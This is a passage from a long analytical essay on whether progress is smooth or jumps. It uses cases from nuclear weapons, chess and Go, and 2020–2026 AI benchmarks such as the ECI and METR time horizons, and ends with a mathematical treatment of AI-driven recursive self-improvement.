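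The evidence on cost supports Wallace. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by mid-1946 raises the figure to $111,000. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. This comparison understates the cost of conventional bombs because it includes only their explosive filling, but there is no sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper at first. They became cheaper later, and a 2013 plan for 3,000 weapons works out at about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent.

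The death toll is a less convincing measure. One reader asked whether it was the right way to judge a bomb's military effect, since nuclear weapons had changed world politics and chemical ones had not. It also leaves out the effort each attack required. Nearly 300 bombers attacked Tokyo that night, while a single aircraft dropped the Hiroshima bomb. Deaths per bomber therefore rose several hundredfold, although deaths per raid hardly changed. Wallace replied that the effort had gone into making the bomb instead, which is true of the first few bombs but became steadily less true as production grew.

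Whether the bomb was a discontinuity therefore depends on the measure. Energy per kilogram jumped enormously, deaths per raid did not, and cost per ton at first stayed level or got worse. But the jump in energy per kilogram made it possible to produce cheap and plentiful bombs once factories existed, and within a decade to build hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful. Someone who had looked only at cost-effectiveness in 1945 would have had little warning of these developments.

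Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump to nuclear weapons. They used a form of energy that people had never exploited, and governments spent heavily on them. They also relied on a chain reaction, which only starts with a critical mass of material. AI Impacts doubts that the chain reaction was directly responsible, and attributes the size of the jump to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

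Another possible reason is that scientists understood the technology late. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that they discovered nuclear weapons were possible only after the weapons had become worth building. Most physicists had thought them impossible a few years earlier. Nobody had considered a small nuclear programme, so no modest investments or modest bombs came first. As soon as governments took the possibility seriously, they judged it worth a large effort.

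The atomic bomb is the closest historical match to the undiscovered learning algorithm that Byrnes predicts. It fits less well if better AI comes from improving the weaker systems that companies have been building and selling for years, because that path lacks a late discovery like the one that made the bomb arrive so abruptly.

The bomb is also evidence about whether a jump gives one party a decisive lead. The Manhattan Project was secret, and the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. The United States did not take over the world, partly because it had very few bombs at first. Software can be copied without factories, so the owner of a new kind of software might be able to use a four-year lead much more fully.

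### Chess and Go

Board games offer the longest precise records of machine ability. Wallace claims that each doubling of computing power adds a similar number of Elo points in chess. This is roughly right over limited ranges, though the gains shrink as programs become stronger. In one test of the program Houdini 3, doubling the positions it could examine from about two million to about four million raised its rating by 79 points, enough to score 61% against the weaker version.

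The ratings of the best chess programs have risen quite smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the top program's rating for each year from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The most noticeable jump equalled about four years of progress and appears in the 2008 ratings, though AI Impacts elsewhere dates it to 2007. Part of it came from a faster computer, which the testers introduced at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

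The 1997 defeat of world champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue did not interrupt this progress. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year when a program's rating passed the highest human rating, about 49 years after programs reached beginner level.

Chess also had a hardware overhang, meaning that better software could have achieved the same playing strength on much older machines. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates the overhang at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. No sudden jump followed, because programmers improved the software in many small steps. An overhang can produce a jump only if someone finds most of the improvement at once.

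Progress in computer Go was less regular. Go players progress through kyu grades, which count down to 1, and then dan grades, which count up. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts the leading program at the end of 1997, Handtalk, at about 6 kyu. It had won two games out of three against young Taiwanese trainee professionals who gave it a head start of 11 stones. This rating may be too high, since strong players could beat programs in 1998 after giving them 25 to 30 stones, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

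The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* explains that the best algorithms scaled poorly or not at all, so Go programmers gained little from the regular doubling of processor speed. That changed in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays out many possible continuations from the current position, tracks which moves tend to win, and spends more time on the promising ones. A faster computer can play out more games, so it chooses better moves.

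Wallace treated this as Go returning to the curve of capability, but it also fits his critics' argument, because one idea changed what hardware could do. Progress was faster for several years, but there was no overnight leap. Programs reached the low dan grades on a popular Go server in 2009 and 5 dan by 2012, gaining about one grade a year.

Forecasts from before this change were mixed. In 1997 somebody polled Go programmers on when a program would reach 1 dan and when one would play at world-champion level. A commenter in Wallace's thread noted that the median guess for 1 dan had been very close. Another commenter, gwern, calculated a median of 2050 for champion level, but personally expected it by 2030. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016, 19 years after the poll rather than the 53 implied by the median. A betting game was much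 more accurate. Hal Finney (1997) reported in *Re: Computers and games* that its odds of a computer becoming Go champion before 2020 were about 60%.

AlphaGo also surprised people who followed Go. In phillip1882's (2015) Go forum poll, *when do you think computers 9 dan?*, 18 of the 21 voters chose 2025 or later. The poll closed on 3 October 2015, and AlphaGo beat a professional player for the first time that same month. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, 2016) reported that experts had expected this to take another decade.

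Surprise doesn't show how large a discontinuity is, though, and the size of this one is uncertain. According to *Discontinuous Progress*, AI Impacts listed recent Go programs, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check. Ratings published in *Nature* in January 2016 by DeepMind, the AI company that developed AlphaGo, allow a rough estimate. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program, at 1,929 Elo points, and AlphaGo at 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 when spread across many. It equated one amateur dan grade with about 230 points, so AlphaGo was four to five grades ahead.

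At the 2009 to 2012 rate of one grade a year, this was a jump of four or five years. But progress had since slowed to about one grade every three years, and Crazy Stone was still only at about 6 dan. At that slower rate, AlphaGo was 12 to 16 years early. On either estimate AlphaGo clearly departed from the trend, though by far less than the hundred years that AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity.

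More computing power during play explains only part of the 961-point gap between Crazy Stone and the single-machine AlphaGo. AlphaGo gained 250 points when DeepMind went from 8 graphics chips to 176, or about 56 points per doubling. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 17 doublings, or over 100,000 times as much computing power. Even at a generous 100 points per doubling, it would take nearly 800 times as much. AlphaGo's eight graphics chips could do perhaps tens of times as much arithmetic as the processors that ran Crazy Stone, which leaves at least about half the gap unexplained.

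Most of the rest came from neural networks that had learned which moves strong players choose and which positions tend to win. One of these networks, choosing moves without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good program that used Monte Carlo tree search. Training also took a lot of computing power, including about three weeks on 50 graphics chips for the network that imitated human players. Earlier Go programmers had not used computing power this way because they lacked a method that could turn it into playing strength.

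DeepMind also brought far more people and money to the problem. A few amateurs had written the early Go programs, and small teams still made the leading ones in 2015. The *Nature* paper had twenty authors, who could draw on Google's resources. Wallace's rule covered effort as well as hardware, so a sudden increase in effort should produce a sudden gain. AlphaGo partly supports his rule, but much of its gain came from neural networks, which researchers had long neglected.

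## How smoothly AI capability has risen up to 2026

The neural networks that lifted AlphaGo above earlier Go programs follow a curve of their own, and researchers have measured it far more exactly than Wallace could measure his. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained language models of many sizes and tested how well each one predicted the next piece of an unfamiliar text. They scored the errors with a number called the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to whatever actually comes next. Each time they multiplied the computing power used in training, the loss fell by a constant factor. If *C* is the computing power,

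loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times as much cuts it by about 21%. Some of the trends they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude. (Later versions of the law include a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and the constant factor applies only to the loss above that floor.)

This is a straight line on a log-log graph, the form Wallace chose for the curve of capability. It is reliable enough to plan with. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But Wallace's claim was about capability, and people care about the loss only because of what a model can do. An 11% fall in loss might enable a model to add three-digit numbers, or it might make no noticeable difference.

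### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects examples of emergent abilities, which it defines as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at that size. If such cases are common, a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

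Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give an answer full credit or none. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct string of digits, the same models improved smoothly. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

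The earlier example of a job with twenty steps, all of which must succeed, also shows how this happens. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of its jobs. At 85% per step it finishes 4%, at 90% it finishes 12%, and at 95% it finishes 36%. Each five-point gain in reliability per step raises the share of finished jobs by a larger amount, first 3 points, then 8, then 24. Grading only finished jobs therefore makes steady improvement in the steps look like almost no progress followed by a leap.

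All-or-nothing scoring and partial-credit scoring are both valid ways to measure AI progress. A customer who needs the whole job done gets a leap in usefulness when a model can finish it. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that people could have predicted many of the leaps with a finer measure. That matters a great deal for how much warning people get, but it doesn't make the effects gradual.

A model's loss is much more predictable than the abilities that come with it. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models of the same size many times from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, one that mastered the task and one that hardly learned it, even when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. So a single model can make a real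 jump while the average over many models rises smoothly, and a company that can afford only one very large training run sees only one result. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Lourie, Hu and Cho, re-examined published data and found that performance on practical tasks closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases.

### One score from many benchmarks

A score that combines many benchmarks depends less on the quirks of any one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single ability score and estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the models that have taken several of them. Epoch AI used the same principle for a separate index of mathematical ability, where the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

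1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. As with chess ratings, adding a fixed amount of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given question by a fixed factor.

The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for some of the models that set records.

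| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in AI progress to April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training process rewards those that succeed. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year, compared with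 6 for models without this training.

The record score has risen without large jumps since o1. No later model up to June 2026 beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year.

The latest score fits the trend less closely. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress with Epoch AI's data, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026. If the best score had risen by 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150, it would have reached about 168 by then, so the new model is about five months ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, about two points above the same line. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift scores by a few points, so one model scoring six points above the line is only weak evidence that the slope has changed again.

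### Which curve predicts best

Any curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit past data well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore tested how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record, compared the predictions with later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the six months after the fitted data ended.

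They compared eight curves, from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which heads towards infinity at a definite date. The others were several curves that bend upwards and a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. They applied these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (which measures capability by the length of task a model can do), an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

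Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep accelerating also did well on individual measures, so the researchers could not settle on a precise growth rate.

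WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training their models for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

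The most useful result for the dispute between Wallace and his critics is that two straight lines fit the data so well. A self-reinforcing process should keep curving upwards, as the hyperbola does. By early 2026 the record looked more like a single change of pace, though these curves are hard to tell apart at first.

### Benchmarks that jump while the index doesn't

Single benchmarks have leapt during the same period. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into small game-like environments without instructions, so that it has to work out the goal by exploring. People can solve all of the environments. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, found that the best system scored about 0.5% in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software. (It scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, so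 the figure depends a lot on what surrounds the model.)

The formula for the chance of a correct answer explains how this can happen without a break in ability. On a set of equally difficult questions with *a* equal to 1, a model whose ability rises in two-unit steps from four units below their difficulty to four units above it will score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and then 98%. The middle two steps add 38 percentage points each, while the first and last add only 10, even though ability rises by the same amount each time. Scores on a benchmark that start near zero will therefore seem to barely move, then rise quickly, then level off near the maximum.

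We can roughly check whether ARC-AGI-3 scores followed this pattern, because ARC Prize also scored Claude Opus 5 at about 30% in late July. Measured in percentage points, progress sped up from 30 points in four months to over 32 points in six weeks. But if we treat the score as a share of correct answers, the odds of success roughly tripled every month in both periods. Three results from different companies can't establish a law, and the test doesn't simply count correct answers, but the most striking jump of 2026 is compatible with very fast but fairly steady improvement.

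Progress can also look like a jump when one follows only a single company. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went from below 10% with Opus 4.5 to 88% with Fable 5 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The two scores may come from different versions of the problem set. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75%, so most of Anthropic's gain was catching up to a competitor.

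### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each AI system, it then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.

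The best time horizon was about two seconds in 2019. It reached about three and a half minutes with GPT-4 in 2023, about three and a half hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and roughly twelve hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put the more recent doubling time at about three and a half months. This raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to more than tenfold.

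The choice of scale matters here too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian found that difficulty for AI was almost flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

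The best models passed through this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up around then may come from the tasks. The easy stretch can't explain why the pace stayed fast afterwards. The horizon doubled about three and a half times in just under a year, from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to twelve hours for Opus 4.6.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that lengthens all the task times by the same proportion raises the trend line without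 changing its slope. The slope could change, though, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for the easier tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

The trend also depends on how often a system has to succeed. Opus 4.6's horizon was above trend at a 50% success rate, but on trend or slightly below at 80%. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% series had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Another wanted to see more models before calling this a trend.

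Some people expect the length of tasks AI can complete to grow faster and faster, since an AI that can plan and correct its own errors over several weeks might also manage several months. A reader objected that a junior programmer who can handle a task of a few weeks can't automatically lead a project lasting years. Longer tasks may require different skills as well as more patience.

By spring 2026 the measure had almost no tasks left that were hard enough to test the best systems. The longest task in the suite took people about 30 hours, and METR considers estimates of horizons above 16 hours unreliable. When a system solves almost every task, researchers have few failures to use in estimating the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%.

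METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

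### Did Claude Mythos Preview leave the trend?

The clearest recent candidate for a break in the trend was Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the model was about on trend by outside estimates of its ECI score, but about six months of progress in two by Anthropic's own version of the index.

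Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's scale. A reader corrected him, pointing out that the outside estimates also used Anthropic's scores, converted to Epoch AI's scale so that people could compare Mythos with other companies' models. The two answers therefore came largely from the same measurements.

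Mythos was a large advance over Anthropic's earlier models but only slightly ahead of the industry's best, which explains much of the disagreement over whether it broke from the trend. The outside estimate of its ECI was about 161, perhaps slightly too high. Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155, so Anthropic gained around six points in two months, or about five months of progress at the usual rate. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6 a month before Mythos, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 two weeks after it.

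Anthropic's slope estimates show that a single model is weak evidence about the trend. When its researchers assumed that the trend changed with Opus 4.5, they found that progress had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. When they moved the change one model later, to Opus 4.6, the same data gave a new slope of 67.4 points a year. Mythos had much more influence on the shorter line.

The time horizon couldn't settle the matter either, because METR's tasks could not reliably distinguish a horizon of about 17 hours from one of about 40. Extending Opus 4.6's twelve hours at the usual pace gives about 17 hours for April, roughly what Globaia shows for the best model at that date. Todd expected around 40 hours based on Anthropic's index.

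Todd listed four possible explanations for the gain. The first was that it was a fluke. The second was that it came from an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating; Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large. The third was that AI systems were acquiring general skills that would keep progress on long tasks accelerating, and the fourth was that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible.

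Later evidence has weakened both. In November, METR published an assessment based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi wrote that the unreleased models rule out a single step at Mythos with the same pace before and after, though someone who looked only at released models could still argue for one.

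The evidence that progress sped up is therefore fairly good for Anthropic, but weaker for the field as a whole. When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up shrank to 1.4 times. According to Globaia, METR says this lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has been catching up, but too low if those competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as the most informative.

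### Tasks that are hard to score

These trends come mostly from tasks with checkable answers. In its November update, METR tried to go beyond these by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest ECI scores.

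In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's curve implies. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than people had predicted by extending that curve. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, so his argument doesn't contradict METR's finding about that company. It does suggest that progress can be smooth and steep on benchmarks but slower in ordinary work.

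This gap fits both sides' expectations. A gradualist can attribute it to the friction Lambert described. Someone who agrees with Nesov can argue that the benchmarks measure the nineteen steps a model does well, but the whole project yields its value only once the model can also do the twentieth, which needs judgement.

### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

Reasoning models are the best available test case, because they were a recognisable new method and their effect shows up in several measures. We can estimate the size of the jump using AI Impacts' definition. If the best ECI score had continued to rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 at the old rate of 6 points a year, it would have reached about 131.4 in September 2024, when o1-mini scored 136.6, and 133 in December, when o1 scored 142.7. That puts o1-mini nearly a year ahead of the old trend and o1 about a year and a half ahead.

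These discontinuities are small by AI Impacts' standards, far below its researchers' ten-year threshold. The change of slope mattered more. At 6 points a year, the ECI would have taken over five years to rise from 130 to Claude Fable 5's 162.5, but it took two. Grace had noticed the same combination of a discontinuity and a change of slope in older technologies.

It is harder to credit one insight, because Epoch AI points out that several things changed within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power while answering. Progress may also have begun to speed up before the first reasoning model, since Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI to April 2024. Its scores for models without reasoning training rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year. The early scores are uncertain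 by several points, but they suggest that ordinary models were also improving faster.

The new method also did not give OpenAI, its inventor, a long lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025 that scored 139.7, above o1-mini and three points below o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 in February, and Google took the record at the end of March, after OpenAI had been ahead for about six and a half months.

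The steeper slope may not last. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost because developers began by spending so little on it. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, they can spend ten times as much on it and raise the total cost by only 9%. Another tenfold increase brings the total to roughly double the original cost, and after that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The post predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no such slowdown up to November 2026, so if the boost is temporary, it lasted at least until then.

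GPT-6 Astra has also become much better at answering without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning) estimates that it can do tasks of about 15 to 40 minutes this way. The same researchers had forecast, using data up to April 2026, that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra nearly exhausted their test, and the true figure might be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would be well ahead of the forecast, which makes this a better candidate for a discontinuity than anything in the ECI.

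The AI industry of 2026 partly matches Wallace's account, with many companies close together and records that fall by small steps. His stronger claim, that each doubling of resources brings the same gain, fits the evidence less well. The LessWrong post cites an estimate that computing power had been growing by three to four times a year, and it argues that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in computing costs. If so, a change of method increased the gain from each doubling of computing power. Wallace could answer that his rule covers all resources, including the effort and money that poured into AI over the same period. Nobody has measured that total well enough to show whether it grew as fast as capability did.

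## The arithmetic of AI improving AI

Comparing the growth rates of capability and effort would test Wallace's rule. The ratio between them also determines what happens when AI systems supply the effort themselves. A steep enough straight line on a log-log graph produces an explosion, although Wallace believed that a straight line ruled one out.

Let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into AI so far, and let *C* be capability. Wallace's line is then

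C = E^r

where *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of effort. Doubling the effort multiplies capability by 1.74 if *r* is 0.8, by 2 if it is 1, and by 2.3 if it is 1.2. On a log-log graph, all three cases are straight lines with slightly different slopes.

While people do the research, the slope affects how quickly capability rises, but nothing feeds back. Now suppose that AI does all the research. It helps to think of capability here as efficiency, meaning how much useful work AI software gets out of a given stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so new effort comes in twice as fast. The rate at which *E* grows is then proportional to *C*, and so to E^r:

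rate of growth of E = k × E^r

The constant *k* sets the starting speed. Each doubling of *E* takes twice as much new effort as the one before, but the effort comes in 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long. The table shows how many years pass if the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings of effort | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
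| 10 | 20.2 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 100.9 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | 7.7 |

If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so progress slows. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is the exponential growth that Wallace saw in chip design. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first.

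When *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which is the growth Wallace said he was arguing against. Yet the line relating capability to effort is straight. The semi-log version of his rule would have supported his argument better, because if each doubling of effort added only a fixed amount of capability, each doubling would eventually take nearly twice as long as the one before.

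### The time for one trip round the loop

The equation assumes that every improvement starts to help immediately. But an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A long generation time slows growth, just as the wait for delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

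Suppose that each generation of AI adds the square of its own capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over three million. If each generation takes six months, this takes two and a half years. But capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If capability grew continuously by the same rule, it would become infinite after six months.

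Shrinking generation times have the opposite effect. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, an unlimited number fit into two years, and capability grows without limit in that time even if each generation adds only one point. The times have to shrink quickly enough, though. If they shrink to a half, a third, then a quarter of a year and so on, their total grows without limit, so capability is still finite at any given date. Ord proves that true runaway growth requires both generation times with a finite total and gains that add up without limit.

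He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the supporting software around a model, in seconds, but he expects the gains from such short loops to run out quickly because they change so little of what makes an AI good at research. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI gets most of its early gains from changes that take effect immediately.

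Ord finds it especially plausible that growth will accelerate while automation shortens the loop, settle into a steady but much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He also shows that even if improvements are continuous, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. This happens if the growth rate is proportional to capability times its logarithm, as it might be if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose. Such cases are rare in the continuous equations, but with a fixed generation time, faster-than-exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time.

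The result is less reassuring than it sounds. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, the eleventh doubling would take three months. If a generation also took three months, the simple equation would become unreliable at about that point, after capability had already risen about 4,000-fold. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring ten years of progress every year.

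Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on whether someone plots Elo points or odds. His analysis removes this difficulty for runaway growth, because if the odds grow without limit by some date, so does their logarithm, which Elo points measure.

### When AI does part of the work

The growth equation also assumes that AI does all the research. If a 1% rise in capability instead raises total research effort by *s*%, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *rs*) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if *rs* is more than 1. For example, if *s* is 0.5, *r* has to be above 2.

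Amdahl's law gives a value for *s*. If AI does 90% of the work, measured by time, and better AI speeds up only that part, *s* starts at 0.9. As the AI gets faster, the human part takes up a larger share of the time, and *s* falls. With *r* at 1.2, progress stops accelerating when *s* falls below 0.83, which happens by the time capability has risen 1.8-fold. If AI does 99% of the work, the acceleration lasts until capability has risen about 20-fold. At 99.9% it lasts for a 200-fold rise, and at 100% it doesn't stop.

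This brings Wallace's and JGWeissman's views closer together. As JGWeissman suspected, the acceleration eventually ends unless the last human step is removed. But a laboratory that had cut the human share from 1% to 0.1% would already be headed for an enormous acceleration, so much of the change could come before anyone removed that last step.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same kind of condition to ask whether AI's feedback on itself is already strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up with no growth in computing power or human labour. They multiply the returns to research by how much research effort responds to capability and by how much capability responds to more efficient algorithms. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

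Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the ECI and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is 9%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 9% a point compounds to about a 3.3-fold rise in productivity each year, and 15% would compound to about a sevenfold rise. On these numbers the feedback isn't yet strong enough, although they think it is getting stronger.

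The 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, so it is only as reliable as those reports. Two of the paper's authors describe the calibration in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore a reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but it is weak evidence about whether one will begin later.

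Even if the feedback passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues think "growth spurts" are likely because AI will improve some parts of model training much more than others. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of the chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double the code's speed. AI might also become very good at research tasks with checkable results while improving slowly at most other work. Progress could then accelerate inside the laboratory with little visible effect on the wider economy.

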